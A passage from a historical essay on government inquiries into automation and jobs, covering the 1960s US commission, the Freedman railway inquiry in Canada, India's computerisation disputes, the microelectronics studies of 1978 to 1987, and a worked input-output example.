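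These were often worse jobs. Davis reported that average weekly earnings across the service sector were about two-thirds of those in goods production, although shorter hours explain some of the gap.

### The warning about black and young workers

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress also used the projections to warn about unemployment among nonwhite workers. These workers held a large share of farm and labouring jobs, which were declining or standing still, and a small share of the professional and office jobs that were growing fastest. The commission calculated that if they kept the same share of each occupation as in 1964, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. If they continued to move into better occupations as quickly as in recent years, it would still be about two and a half times the national rate. With national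 unemployment at 3 percent, those ratios mean rates of more than 15 percent and about 7.5 percent.

In 1975 the nonwhite unemployment rate was nearly 14 percent and the national rate was 8.5 percent, a ratio of 1.6. Recessions tend to lower the ratio because they also put many white workers out of work, so 1969 is a better test. National unemployment was then 3.5 percent, close to what the Bureau had assumed, and the ratio was about 1.8, compared with a little under two in 1964. The gap remained very wide, but it did not grow as the commission had feared.

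The commission's members could reply that they had described what would happen if nothing changed, and much did change. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in hiring from July 1965, and the share of nonwhite workers in white-collar jobs rose faster than before, from about a fifth in the mid-1960s to about a third in 1975. Neither of the commission's conditions therefore held.

But the calculation was doubtful even by the commission's own reasoning. Nonwhite workers made up about a ninth of the labour force, so if 15 percent of them were unemployed and the national rate was 3 percent, the white rate would have to be about 1.5 percent. Employers would have been very short of white workers while turning away large numbers of black ones. The commission explained unemployment in general with its theory of a labour queue but did not apply it to race. That theory implies that employers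 would have hired more black workers long before the white rate fell that low.

The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stopped looking for work. The share of nonwhite men who had a job or were looking for one fell from about 80 percent in 1964 to about 71 percent in 1975, while the share among white men fell from 81 to 79 percent. Some of the men who left the labor force were students or retirees, but unemployment rates alone still make the period look better for black men than it was.

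The warning about the young was vaguer. It was that if every occupation kept its 1964 mix of ages, far more people aged 14 to 24 would want jobs than there would be openings for them, and youth unemployment would get worse relative to the total. But the mix changed as employers hired huge numbers of young people, many of them in shops and restaurants. Teenage unemployment rose from about 16 percent in 1964 to about 20 percent in 1975, but its ratio to the national rate fell from roughly three to a little over two. In 1973, before the slump, the ratio was still about three, so it had not worsened in better years either.

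The members considered race and age separately, and the Bureau's tables had no figure for young black people. Over the same eleven years, unemployment rose from about 15 to 18 percent among white teenagers and from about 27 to 37 percent among nonwhite teenagers.

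## Case studies of workplaces and labour disputes

The US Automation Commission ordered studies of workplaces and single industries because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' aggregate job counts didn't show what individual employers did, such as what a bank did with its bookkeepers in the year its computer arrived. The Bureau wrote a study of job loss at individual establishments, Joseph Newhouse wrote one on banks, and other experts covered steelmaking, farming and the skills that automated jobs required. Governments in Canada and India appointed inquiries after workers had already resisted a new technology, and those inquiries also had to consider who should decide when it was introduced.

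### How firms cut jobs without dismissing people

Before the commission existed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1960) had studied 20 private offices that installed computers. About 2,800 people worked in the affected sections. About a year later, roughly a third of them had moved to other jobs in the same company, a smaller number had quit or retired, and the companies had dismissed only a handful.

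Firms cut jobs mainly through attrition, or not replacing people who leave. Suppose an insurance company employs 1,000 clerks and 150 of them leave each year. If a computer eliminates 200 posts over two years, the company will have 300 vacancies and can fill 100 of them without dismissing anyone. This spares the existing clerks, but 200 people who would have joined the company must look for work elsewhere, and studies of the company will not include them.

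Banks were well suited to reducing bookkeeping jobs through attrition. When Newhouse (1966) examined the industry for the commission in *Technological change in banking*, banks were printing account numbers on cheques in magnetic ink so that machines could sort them and computers could update the accounts, work that bookkeepers had done at keyboards. But Americans were writing more cheques every year, banks were opening branches and needed many more tellers, and many bookkeepers were young women who did not stay long. A growing industry like this could absorb a great deal of automation with little hardship, so it is a poor guide to the effects of automation in a shrinking one.

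The commission's members favoured attrition and wanted firms to plan for it by studying the ages of their staff and how many usually left. They also made a good argument that it is kinder to cut obsolete jobs while business is good. A firm that keeps those jobs through a boom will probably cut them in the next slump, when the workers have the least chance of finding other work.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress was too optimistic about how easily people changed jobs. It reported that about 8 million Americans changed employers in 1961, that 40 percent of them had no unemployment in between, and that another 25 percent were working again within four weeks. But only about a third of these moves followed an involuntary job loss. The rest of the people moved to better themselves or for reasons such as illness. The 35 percent who were out of work for longer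 than four weeks could therefore include almost everyone who had lost a job.

Case studies were more useful on retraining. *Implications of Automation and Other Technological Developments* (1963), a Bureau of Labor Statistics bibliography, lists a study of older workers who retrained at four industrial plants. The Bureau found that age was a poor guide to how well someone would do, which mattered because employers often assumed that a man of 50 could not learn. The commissioners thought people were best trained on the job. They complained that managers seldom promoted skilled craftsmen to technical posts, even though many could have learned work that firms were giving to junior engineers. However, a plant that retrains its own staff already has jobs for them, while a miner in a town with no other employer could pass the same course and still be unemployed.

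### Whether automation raised or lowered skill

James Bright doubted that automation would leave work only for technicians, which people who worried about it often assumed. His paper for the commission drew on his 1950s study of 13 of the most automated production systems in the United States. He ranked machinery on a scale of 17 levels. At level 1 people work with their bare hands, at level 4 they guide a power tool, at level 9 the machine measures the work, and at level 17 it anticipates what it will have to do and adjusts itself.

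Bright found that the operator needed more skill up to about level 4, because a person was still controlling an increasingly powerful tool. Beyond that the machine took over control, and the operator needed less dexterity, then less judgement and finally less knowledge. A machinist at a hand-controlled lathe has to know how fast to cut each metal, while someone minding an automatic lathe may only have to load it and notice when it stops. Some maintenance workers needed to know more, but they were a small part of the workforce. Bright warned that employers who demanded unnecessary qualifications would shut out people who could do the work.

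He chose his plants because they were unusually automated. Morris Horowitz and Irwin Herrnstadt studied more ordinary workplaces, comparing how the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* described the same jobs in 1949 and 1965 in meatpacking, tyres, machine shops, medical services and banking. Many jobs had changed, but the gains and losses in skill nearly cancelled out. The dictionary's analysts did not revisit every job for each edition, so the method probably missed some changes.

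The commissioners asked whether the demand for highly educated people was outrunning the supply, and wrote that "no confident answer can be given". White-collar workers had risen from 35 to 44 percent of the workforce between 1947 and 1964, but the commissioners pointed out that many clerical jobs were unskilled and many manual ones highly skilled. They also noted that Japan and Western Europe were running sophisticated industries with workers who had much less schooling than Americans. They attributed the shift towards white-collar work less to new machines within each industry than to the growth of schools, hospitals and finance, which had always employed such people.

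Later research supports them on that point. *The Changing Skill Requirements of Jobs in the U.S. Economy* (Rumberger, 1981) separated the two kinds of change from 1960 to 1976. People were moving into more skilled occupations, which raised the average. Within occupations, skill requirements moved towards the middle, with fewer jobs at the very top and bottom. Rumberger also used the dictionary, so his results share its weaknesses. The 1987 National Academy of Sciences panel likewise expected new technology to have little effect on the overall level of skill.

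Kunst (2019), however, argues in *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* that economists missed a large decline in skill on the factory floor since the 1950s because they put all production workers in one group. Automation reduced the demand for craftsmen in many countries, leaving fewer jobs in which people with little schooling could learn a valuable trade. This decline is much closer to what Bright found in factories than to the reassuring average. It may also help explain why pay fell for men without degrees while the economy was creating skilled work. The commission had Bright's evidence when it left relative pay out of its forecasts.

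### From a sample of offices to a whole country

In 1956 Britain's Department of Scientific and Industrial Research published *Automation*, a report on technical trends and what they would mean for managers and workers. It predicted that the new equipment would spread gradually. That spring, however, the Standard Motor Company announced that it would lay off about 3,000 men in Coventry while it re-equipped its tractor factory, and some 11,000 workers walked out. The unions wanted everyone to work shorter hours until the new machines were ready, but the company refused. Newspapers treated the strike as the first battle over automation. But car sales were also falling, and in June the British Motor Corporation dismissed 6,000 people because of the slump alone, so Standard might well have laid off many of its men even without the new machines.

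For *Computers in Offices* (1965), the Ministry of Labour's Manpower Research Unit surveyed offices that used computers and forecast their effect on office jobs nationwide. It expected the number of office computers to increase tenfold by 1974, and computers to take over about 300,000 posts, or roughly 9 percent of office work. It also expected ordinary growth to create 700,000 office jobs over the same period, leaving a net gain of about 400,000, so computers would merely relieve a shortage of clerks. The unit was more worried about the 71,000 people it expected to be working with computers. Programming seemed to require the aptitudes of young people, and the unit wondered what would become of programmers in middle age.

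In July 1969 the MP Ted Fletcher asked for an inquiry into the social problems that computers were causing. According to Hansard (1969), the minister replied that a second survey was already under way, with special attention to "the social and human effects". *Computers in offices, 1972* (HMSO, 1972) reported the findings. The census provides a rougher but independent check on the original forecast. Britain had about 3 million clerical workers in 1961 and about 3.5 million in 1971, so the ministry was right that office jobs would keep growing despite the computer, and roughly right about how quickly.

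The census can't confirm the figure of 300,000, because nobody can count the clerks employers would have hired without computers. The optimistic part of the forecast came from an assumption that office work would keep growing, not from visits to offices, and the unit had little idea why office work had grown until then. As Hansard (1968) records, the ministry published a study of growth from 1921 to 1961 only in March 1968, as a first step towards finding the reasons. An MP immediately complained that it made no comparison with other industrial countries.

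The American commissioners did not try to add up their case studies. They wrote that changes in employment are "only an indication, not a measure, of the displacement of individuals". A worker may lose one job and move to another in the same plant without changing any statistic. Another may see the layoffs coming, quit early, and be recorded as having left by choice.

The number of jobs a machine eliminates is partly up to the people in the plant. In *Industrial Relations and Automation*, Killingsworth (1962) pointed out that automation sometimes eliminates a job but more often takes away part of the work in several jobs, and the employer can then combine what is left. If a computer does a third of the work of three clerks, one company may keep two of them, while another may keep all three and answer its letters faster, and a union contract may settle which happens. Killingsworth thought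 that the variety of machines and bargaining arrangements severely limited general conclusions.

The choice of cases also matters. The National Association of Manufacturers, for instance, collected examples of good solutions to employment problems from its members and circulated them to other firms. A firm that had handled a layoff badly had little reason to send in an example. The worst losses may also occur in a plant with no new machines. If one bakery automates, cuts its prices and takes half of another bakery's customers, a visitor to the first will find a growing business and contented staff, but a study of automation would probably leave out the second.

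### The trains that no longer stopped

Canada's best-known inquiry began with a railway problem that a national average would have hidden. Railway companies had built terminals about 125 miles apart because steam engines needed servicing at that interval. Crews changed at the terminals and lived nearby with their families. Diesel engines could go much further, so the Canadian National Railways planned to run trains straight through some of these terminals with the same crew, a practice known as a run-through.

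On Sunday 25 October 1964, the company tried to begin run-throughs at Nakina in northern Ontario and Wainwright in Alberta. More than 2,800 workers booked off sick. The prime minister announced an inquiry the next day, and the workers then returned. The government appointed Samuel Freedman, a judge of the Manitoba Court of Appeal, to conduct it. The Quebec journal *Relations industrielles* published long extracts from his report in *Changements technologiques et convention collective* (1966).

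Freedman thought the company should have anticipated the trouble. Run-throughs had caused friction for at least six years, and the unions had taken their complaint to members of Parliament in 1963. The company was confident because earlier run-throughs had seemed to work well after some initial opposition. It had also refused to compensate men who had to move and lost money on their houses. The Railway Act already provided for compensation when a company closed a station or a terminal, and a parliamentary committee had suggested extending this provision to run-throughs, but the law had not changed by the time the trains were due to run.

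The unions argued that run-throughs would save hardly any time or money, and that longer shifts would make tired crews dangerous. Freedman did not recommend banning run-throughs. He wrote that change was a law of life and that stubborn resistance to technical progress harmed everyone, including workers. But he also found the law seriously unfair, because unions could not strike while a collective agreement was in force, yet the company could change working conditions then unless the agreement prohibited it. The company had acted legally at Nakina, but Freedman thought it should not have had the right to make such changes.

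Freedman proposed a procedure to fix this. The company would give the union 30 days' notice of a run-through and try to negotiate. If they could not agree on how serious the change was, either side could ask an arbitrator whether it would materially alter working conditions. If the arbitrator found that it would, the company would have to wait until the agreement came up for renewal, when the union could bargain over the change and, if necessary, strike. Otherwise, the company could go ahead at once. Freedman preferred the railways and unions to adopt this procedure voluntarily. If they did not, he wanted Parliament to legislate, and he suggested a form of law that would also cover new technology in other industries.

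He thought the cost of protecting workers should come out of the savings from the new technology. The company should compensate a man who had to sell his house for less than its fair value, cover the cost of breaking a lease, and move his furniture from door to door instead of from station to station. Anyone who had worked there for a year and lost his job should get severance pay. The car workers' union similarly suggested to the US Automation Commission that the government hold back half of each firm's tax credit for new investment and put the money into a fund for workers the firm displaced. The firm would get back whatever was left after five years. The commissioners passed the idea on to the Treasury for study.

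Towns were harder to protect. Wainwright had an army camp and oil nearby, but Nakina depended heavily on the railway. Freedman wanted the town to have 30 days' notice as well, and the right to ask the federal transport board for a hearing. The board would be able to decide how and when the company made the change, but could not block it. If the board ordered a delay in the public interest, the public would have to reimburse the company. Freedman admitted that nobody could guarantee a town's survival. Thirty days was also very little time to sell a house in a place that was about to lose its main employer.

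A study of unemployment could easily have missed all of this. A train driver who moved from Nakina to the next terminal never lost his job, so the statisticians would have counted him as employed. But he might have lost his house and much of his savings with it, while the shopkeeper who stayed behind lost his customers. The American commissioners also thought the hardest cases were people with specialised skills in isolated places, and gave coal miners as their main example.

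### Bargaining and notice in law

The railways and unions made agreements on technological change before Parliament legislated on it. *Technological Change and the Adjustment Process*, Howard's thesis on Canada's two big railways, calls Freedman's report the main cause of this "rash of technological change agreements". In 1972 Parliament amended the Canada Labour Code to require employers to give the union at least 90 days' notice, later 120, of any technological change likely to affect a significant number of employees. The union could then ask the labour board for permission to reopen bargaining before the agreement expired, and could eventually strike. Manitoba, Saskatchewan and British Columbia passed similar laws in the early 1970s.

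The federal law went further than Freedman's main proposal, which would have postponed a serious change until the next round of bargaining. But it covered only industries under federal control, such as railways, banks and airlines, which employed about a tenth of Canadian workers. It also had a large exception, since employers and unions could agree on help for displaced workers and state in their contract that the law's procedure would not apply. Unions have rarely used the procedure. It may still have helped workers, because the possibility of reopening the contract could have made employers more generous when they wrote it, but this effect is hard to separate from the ordinary strength of the unions.

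The railway workers did not keep their jobs for good. *Employment Security and Job Loss* (Ehrlich and Russell, 2003) traces the shrinking of the national railways from 1956 to 1995. Canadian National had about 130,000 employees in the early 1950s and fewer than 30,000 by 1995. Run-throughs were only one cause of the decline, since lorries, cars and aeroplanes also took much of the railway's traffic. Strong contracts made the decline easier for existing workers and affected its pace, but could not create railway jobs for their children.

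The US Automation Commission also admired collective bargaining, though it wanted no new law to enforce it. Pacific dockers had reached the most famous such agreement in 1960, when they accepted new cargo-handling machinery and employers agreed to pay about $29 million over several years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. In New York, by contrast, a newspaper strike over pay and automated typesetting lasted 114 days in 1962 and 1963. The commissioners acknowledged that bargaining sometimes failed "spectacularly" to deal with change. They blamed the habit of leaving everything to exhausted negotiators in the last weeks of a contract, and wanted employers and unions to talk continuously. This advice was sensible for unionised workplaces, but most American workers did not belong to a union.

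The commissioners took a similar view of advance notice. According to the commission, the United States was the only industrialised country that let employers close large plants without warning. That was an exaggeration, because Canadian governments did not require notice of mass layoffs until around 1970. American managers worried that workers would leave early or stop trying, and that competitors would take advantage. The commissioners replied that recent research had found little sign of people leaving early, especially when it meant losing severance pay. They urged companies to give as much notice as possible, and the federal government to do the same before cancelling a big contract.

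UEFAP's *Learning to Live With the Computer* describes a computer manufacturer that advised its customers to call all the office staff together as soon as they had signed the contract, explain what the machine would do, and admit that some jobs would disappear through normal turnover and retirement. The manufacturer often met resistance, and some managers disliked telling even their own colleagues about the computer. In one firm, the sales manager still did not have the full facts several months after it had arrived.

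Voluntary notice did not become normal in the United States, and Congress made notice mandatory in 1988. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, whatever the cause. *Advance Notice Provisions in Plant Closing Legislation*, published that year by the economists Ronald Ehrenberg and George Jakubson, found that notice helped some workers avoid unemployment altogether. It found no sign that the best workers left early, which had been employers' main fear. The commission had therefore been right about that fear, but wrong to think that encouragement would be enough. The law has had a limited effect. It exempts many layoffs, and federal auditors estimated that employers gave notice in only about a third of the 2001 closings and layoffs that appeared to be covered.

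### India and the office computer

India's inquiry dealt with a more radical demand. In the 1960s the Life Insurance Corporation, a state monopoly, wanted to move its records onto computers. Its employees expected the machines to eliminate clerical jobs when secure office work was already very hard to get. In Calcutta, union members stood guard around an office building for months to keep a computer out. In 1969 the central government appointed a committee under the economist V. M. Dandekar to consider how far automation should go.

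The membership of the committee behind the *Report of the Committee on Automation* (Dandekar, Ramanujam and colleagues, 1972) was designed for compromise. It included the trade unionists G. Ramanujam and Satish Loomba, and Naval Tata, from one of the country's largest business families. According to *People's Democracy*, a communist weekly that supported the insurance workers, the committee recommended that employers negotiate the terms with unions before introducing computers. The weekly described this as an important victory. Like Freedman, the committee gave workers a say in how computers were introduced, but not the outright ban that some of them wanted.

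The dispute was still going on in August 1972, when the member of Parliament S. M. Banerjee asked whether the committee had recommended a powerful computer at Ahmedabad, and why the government was accepting this despite fierce opposition from the insurance workers. The finance minister, Yeshwantrao Chavan, replied that the committee had made no such recommendation (Parliament of India, *Installation of powerful Computer System at Ahmedabad*, 1972). Meanwhile, other parts of the state went on using computers, including the railways, where an audit of the machines led to the Public Accounts Committee's *Computerisation in Government Departments* (1976).

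Banks followed a decade later. In 1983 the main bank unions signed a settlement that allowed a limited amount of mechanisation, and in 1984 a committee under C. Rangarajan of the Reserve Bank set out a plan to introduce it in stages. According to The 1991 Project's *Report of the Committee on Mechanization of the Banking Industry*, small branches were to get simple machines for posting ledgers and larger ones a connected system. The second stage, in 1988 and 1989, was to reach another 6,000 branches. The committee also wanted banks to train their staff and guarantee their jobs during the change. Unions continued to resist, but the banks went ahead, and a further plan in 1988 led to fully computerised branches and cash machines.

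By 2010 almost all branches of India's state-owned banks had computerised all their main work. Around 2001, more than 100,000 of the banks' employees, roughly a tenth of the staff, had accepted a payment to retire voluntarily. The Life Insurance Corporation also computerised, after talks with the union that had once kept computers out. People's Democracy now accepts that computers created new jobs in some fields, above all in information technology.

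### The case for and against slowing adoption

The Indian unions had a better economic argument than their critics usually allowed. Computers were expensive imports and India was short of foreign currency, while clerks were cheap and plentiful. If a computer only replaced clerks who could find no other job, the company would save their wages, but the country would lose foreign currency and gain very little output. An American insurer with a shortage of clerks was in almost the opposite position, so a computer could be worth buying there even if it would be a waste of money in India.

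The Hindu made the opposing case in an editorial during the dispute. India had only 100 sophisticated business machines, against 1,750 in the Soviet Union and 40,000 in the United States, and the paper feared that Indian costs would soon be uncompetitive. The comparison is not very persuasive, because the American economy was nearly twenty times as large as India's and its much higher wages were bound to lead it to use more machines to save labour. The paper's stronger example was Hindustan Steel, which received ore of a different quality every day. Electronic controls allowed it to adjust its blast furnaces so that the steel came out the same, which no number of extra clerks could have done. Restricting computers in general would have stopped them from doing new work like this as well as from taking over old work.

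The harm the delay did to India is hard to measure. Bank customers put up with handwritten ledgers and slow transfers for years longer than they needed to, but unions were not the only reason. The government restricted imports and taxed computers heavily until the 1980s, and IBM left the country in 1978 rather than give up full ownership of its Indian business. Even without union opposition, the banks might have struggled to buy computers. The benefit of the delay is just as hard to measure, although many clerks did retire before computers arrived in their workplaces.

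The argument for a short delay is much stronger than for a long one. At Nakina, the company would have kept the savings while a few hundred families bore most of the harm, and it would have lost little by waiting until the next contract. Those months could have given people time to move, retrain or retire. They would also have given the company a reason to offer compensation, since it could start sooner if the union consented. A delay of many years does less for workers whose jobs are at risk, because most of them will have left by then anyway. It also postpones cheaper or better services for everyone who would have gained from them.

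Even a well-designed delay mainly helps people who already have jobs. The unions in both countries represented railway crews and office clerks, who were entitled to a hearing, but nobody spoke for the young Indians who wanted to become clerks or for those who might have found work sooner in businesses that needed a modern bank. Freedman at least gave the town a hearing as well as the union, but he could not help people who had not yet been hired.

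## Expert forecasts in the microelectronics inquiries of 1978 to 1987

Governments began studying automation again in the late 1970s, when cheap microprocessors arrived during a long slump. After the oil price rise of 1973, unemployment climbed across Western Europe and stayed high even when output recovered. In Britain, it rose from about 600,000 people in 1974 to about 1.4 million in 1978.

Microprocessors also threatened service jobs, whereas earlier machines had mainly replaced workers on farms and in factories. For thirty years, offices, shops and public services had taken on those workers, largely because output per worker grew slowly in services. If microprocessors cut office jobs as tractors had cut farm jobs, displaced workers would have no obvious source of new work. Few offices had the equipment yet, so there were no statistics on its effects, and the inquiries relied mostly on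 the judgement of people who knew the technology or the industries.

### Nora and Minc in France

In December 1976 President Giscard d'Estaing asked Simon Nora, a senior inspector at the finance ministry, how France should computerise and what a future commission should study. Nora and his younger colleague Alain Minc replied in January 1978 with a report that became a best-seller. *The Computerization of Society* (1980), the English edition, describes a coming merger of computers with telephone and satellite networks, which Nora and Minc called "telematics".

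Simon Nora and Alain Minc had little faith in economic models, which they called "both deficient and inherently inadequate". They relied mainly on specialists' studies of important industries and on what managers expected to happen to their own staff. Nora told the French president that contributors had spoken more freely than they would have in a formal commission, but that the work left out subjects nobody had wanted to take up.

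The two men thought employment would depend on how quickly computers eliminated jobs and how quickly they created them. They were certain that computers would soon reduce the labour needed for each unit of output. Cheaper French products would also win customers and create jobs, but more slowly and only under the right conditions. They expected staff savings of about 30 percent in both banking and insurance within ten years. They also expected slower change in the social security offices, a gradual loss of business letters at the post office, and "massive" effects on the country's 800,000 secretaries. Most industrial managers told them that factories could grow without hiring.

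The 30 percent saving forecast for banks was a share of the staff they would otherwise have needed. Suppose a bank has 1,000 employees and would need 1,430 in ten years to handle its extra business by existing methods. With a 30 percent saving, it would need about 1,000 and dismiss nobody. The distinction soon got lost. In the Trade Union Information and Research Centre's *Unions and the challenge of technology*, an Australian handbook, the insurance employees' union reported a French prediction that 30 percent of insurance staff would become redundant.

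French commercial banks employed roughly a quarter of a million people in both 1980 and 1990. Estimating how many jobs the new computers saved requires guessing how many people the banks would have employed without them. Nora and Minc reported that bank staff had been growing by 5 to 10 percent a year. Even at 5 percent, staff numbers would have risen by 63 percent in ten years, so keeping them level was a saving of nearly 40 percent. But the banks had opened thousands of branches after 1967 and would probably have slowed their hiring anyway. If their staffing needs had grown by only 2 percent a year, the saving was 18 percent. The forecast was fairly accurate about the number of people in banks, but nobody can say how much of the result was due to computers. Insurers did not cut a third of their staff either.

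Nora and Minc were wrong about where jobs would disappear. Between 1978 and 1990, French services added more than 2 million jobs, while industry lost about a million. Unemployment roughly doubled, as they had feared, even though services kept hiring. They also expected the fax machine to reduce the volume of letters, which instead grew for more than twenty years until e-mail reduced it.

Nora and Minc did not want France to slow the adoption of computers, because a country with a trade deficit and expensive imported oil could not risk falling behind. They wanted industries that faced foreign competition to become as productive as possible, and they wanted new jobs in services such as health, education and transport, where low productivity would do less harm. They warned that the two aims would be hard to balance, since raising productivity too fast would cause intolerable unemployment and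 expanding services too fast would cause a trade deficit. The Socialist government elected in 1981 soon ran into trade trouble. It hired heavily in the public sector and raised spending, imports surged, and it had to change course in 1983 after three devaluations.

Nora and Minc's other main recommendation was a national telecommunications policy strong enough to counter IBM, which they expected to control the new networks by satellite. IBM gave up its satellite business in the mid-1980s. They also wanted a ministry of communications and a telephone company separate from the post office. France separated the two in 1991. The telephone administration gave households free Minitel terminals, on which people could look up numbers, book trains and exchange messages. Nora and Minc are known as forerunners of the Minitel, although engineers were already developing it when the two men wrote their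 report.

### The British studies

In March 1978 the BBC broadcast *Now the Chips Are Down*, a documentary that showed machines replacing skilled workers and asked what the government planned to do. The prime minister, James Callaghan, turned to the Central Policy Review Staff, a small think tank in the Cabinet Office, which reported that November. A separate Department of Employment study group under Jonathan Sleigh published its findings about a year later.

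Both groups consisted of officials who consulted industry and weighed its views. The Ministry of Labour's 1965 study of office computers had estimated how many posts would go, but neither group gave a national total. They expected the chip to spread gradually and did not expect it to cause mass unemployment. They thought Britain would lose more jobs by adopting it late than early, because foreign firms would take British customers.

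This became the standard official view in most of the countries that held inquiries. It is a good argument for any one country, but not for all of them together. If every country automates at the same speed, none takes customers from the others, and total employment depends on whether people spend what they save from lower prices. The public was asking about total employment, but the officials had answered a question about competition between countries.

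They were still much closer to the truth than the pessimists. The Trade Union Information and Research Centre handbook cited a forecast by the chairman of a British software company that about a million manufacturing jobs would be lost by 1980, and another 1.25 million in commerce. It also repeated a British estimate of six million redundancies within five years. Manufacturing lost well under half a million jobs between 1978 and 1980. It then lost more than a million by 1983, and unemployment passed 3 million, but high interest rates and a strong pound contributed more to this than the chip did. When the Policy Studies Institute, a London research body, surveyed factories in 1983, it attributed only about a twentieth of recent manufacturing job losses to microelectronics. Its figure covered only factories that used the chip, so it left out any jobs lost at their competitors.

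Economists at the University of Sussex later tried to forecast 17 British industries one at a time. They compared output per worker on the newest equipment with the industry's average, since a wide gap meant firms could save a lot of labour as they replaced old machines. They projected little growth in jobs, or a decline, for many industries. The National Academies' *Technology and Employment* (1987) attributed these results partly to slow British growth and competition from imports. The method also could not trace how a change in one industry affected its suppliers.

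The government mostly followed the advice to hurry. It paid firms to investigate uses for microprocessors, and from 1980 it ran a programme to bring computers into schools.

### The Myers committee in Australia

Rupert Myers, an Australian university vice-chancellor, had two colleagues on his committee, A. G. Coogan of the mining company Nabalco and W. C. Mansfield, federal secretary of the telecommunications union whose dispute had led to the inquiry. In 20 months they produced four volumes, but they did not estimate how many jobs would disappear. *Technology urged on Australia*, an NZPA news agency report from August 1980, attributes this to the many foreign experts they met who thought accurate predictions were impossible. The committee conceded that some jobs would go and expected more skilled and less unskilled work in the long run.

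Unions had made a bolder forecast. According to NZPA, they predicted in their submissions that computers would eliminate almost two million jobs by 1984, nearly a third of all jobs in Australia. Employment instead rose from about 6.3 million in August 1980 to about 6.5 million four years later, despite a severe recession in between.

The argument over banks was more serious, because both sides had evidence. Myers and his colleagues expected only "some reduction in the rate of growth of employment opportunities". The bank employees' union, which called them the "Myopic" committee, forecast that technology already on the market could displace 30 to 40 percent of bank staff and create only 5 to 10 percent as many new jobs, for a net loss of 25,000 to 30,000. The union pointed out that bank employment had risen by 46 percent between 1967 and 1975 but by only 2 percent in the next three years.

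The union's own figures also suggest a slower change. At one large bank, transactions grew by 78.6 percent between 1966 and 1978 and staff by 49.4 percent, so transactions per employee rose by about 20 percent, or 1.5 percent a year. To do the same work with 35 percent fewer people after ten years, a bank would need gains of about 4.4 percent a year. The union thought this could happen because cash machines and electronic payments were fundamentally different from earlier computers. It was right that these technologies would eventually cut jobs, but it expected the cuts too early. Australian banks employed more people at the end of the 1980s than at the start, as deregulation brought new competitors and new business. They made their deep cuts in the 1990s.

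The committee's main recommendation was that Australia adopt new technology as fast as its competitors, with a "safety net" for people who lost their jobs. Employers would give early notice, time off to look for work, and help with training and moving while people were still on the payroll. Compensation would depend on age and length of service, preferably under standard terms in all awards, the legally binding agreements that set Australian pay and conditions.

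Fraser strongly agreed that it was necessary to keep up with competitors and promised to respond to the rest. The largest change came in 1984, under another government, when the national industrial tribunal ruled on a test case that the unions had brought. The ruling required employers under federal awards to consult their staff about major changes and to pay severance.

### The Dutch group and what outlasted it

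The Dutch science minister chose Gerhart Rathenau, a physicist who had helped run the Philips research laboratory, to chair an advisory group on microelectronics. The group reported in November 1979, according to the Dutch economics weekly ESB (1980). An English edition followed within months as *The social impact of micro-electronics* (Advisory Group on Micro-Electronics, 1980).

The Ministry of Social Affairs had hired a British firm, Metra Consulting Group, to study jobs. The consultants expected demand to fall for typists, clerks, and skilled and semi-skilled factory workers. They also expected new jobs elsewhere, but thought nothing certain could be said about the total number of jobs. ESB reported that Rathenau's group considered the long-run social and cultural changes at least as important as the economic ones.

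A more detailed Dutch study divided the economy into 22 sectors and 28 groups of occupations. In an article about it, ESB (1982) reported that firms found people a bigger obstacle than equipment. They most often blamed ignorance of what the technology could do, followed by resistance to reorganisation and a lack of trained staff. This helps to explain why engineers usually predicted faster change than occurred. Even if a machine could do a clerk's work in 1980, an office would not use it until a manager knew about it and was willing to rearrange the office.

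Dutch unemployment rose above 10 percent in the early 1980s, then fell for most of the next two decades as computers spread. Metra's consultants were right about typists and factory workers, and they were sensible not to estimate the total effect on employment.

Rathenau's group also recommended that the country study the social effects of technology continuously. In 1986 the government set up a small technology assessment office, which studies how new technologies might affect society and informs parliament and the public. It has been called the Rathenau Institute since 1994 and has moved on to subjects such as genetics, privacy and AI.

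None of the other inquiries left anything so durable. France founded an agency to promote computing in 1979 but closed it in 1987. Margaret Thatcher abolished the Central Policy Review Staff in 1983. The British and French parliaments both have technology assessment offices, but neither grew out of the microelectronics studies. The US Congress already had one, founded in 1972, but a new majority looking for cuts closed it in 1995.

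The Dutch office probably lasted because Rathenau's group had asked for a permanent activity rather than an answer to one question. The office could choose new subjects, whereas one set up only to forecast how many jobs the chip would destroy would have lost its purpose by 1990. Administratively, it belonged to the Royal Academy of Sciences rather than to a ministry. A long public argument over nuclear power had also convinced Dutch politicians that they needed such advice.

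### Expert judgement and economic models

A banking expert can estimate how many tellers a cash machine replaces, but will rarely know how many people it takes to build the machine or what customers will do with the money they save. Economists tried to estimate these wider effects with models of the whole economy. *Some Economic Implications of Technical Change in Australia to 1990–91* (Dixon and Vincent, 1980) used forecasts of each industry's technology in a model called SNAPSHOT to project which industries might grow and how employment would change. The forecasts drew on work by the Australian government's Bureau of Industry Economics, so the results still depended on human judgement about the technology. Critics objected to the approach, and Dixon, Vincent and their colleague Alan Powell published a reply in September 1980.

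The best-known attempt was an American study by Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin. Leontief, who had reviewed the 1966 report, had won a Nobel prize for input-output analysis, a method that tracks what each industry buys from the others. In 1982, before carrying out the study, he complained that only Austria had systematically assessed the new technology's effects on jobs.

The method works as follows. Suppose an economy has two industries, goods and services, and customers buy $16 million of goods and $100 million of services a year. Each dollar's worth of services also uses 20 cents' worth of goods, such as paper and machines. Each dollar's worth of goods uses 50 cents' worth of services, such as transport and bookkeeping. In millions of dollars:

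goods output = 16 + 0.2 × services output

services output = 100 + 0.5 × goods output

Both equations hold when goods output is 40 and services output is 120. Suppose offices install computers. They then need 30% fewer workers but twice as many goods for each unit of output, and customers buy exactly what they bought before.

| | Before computers | After computers |
|---|---|---|
| Goods used per $1 of services | 20 cents | 40 cents |
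| Goods output | $40 million | $70 million |
| Services output | $120 million | $135 million |
| Workers per $1 million of goods | 5 | 5 |
| Workers per $1 million of services | 10 | 7 |
| Workers in goods | 200 | 350 |
| Workers in services | 1,200 | 945 |
| All workers | 1,400 | 1,295 |

Someone who studied only the offices would report a labour saving of 30 percent, but the saving for the whole economy is 7.5 percent because factories hire people to build the computers and need more services themselves. If customers then bought about 8 percent more of everything, employment would return to 1,400. But a standard input-output model does not link lower costs to higher sales, so an economist has to add that link separately.

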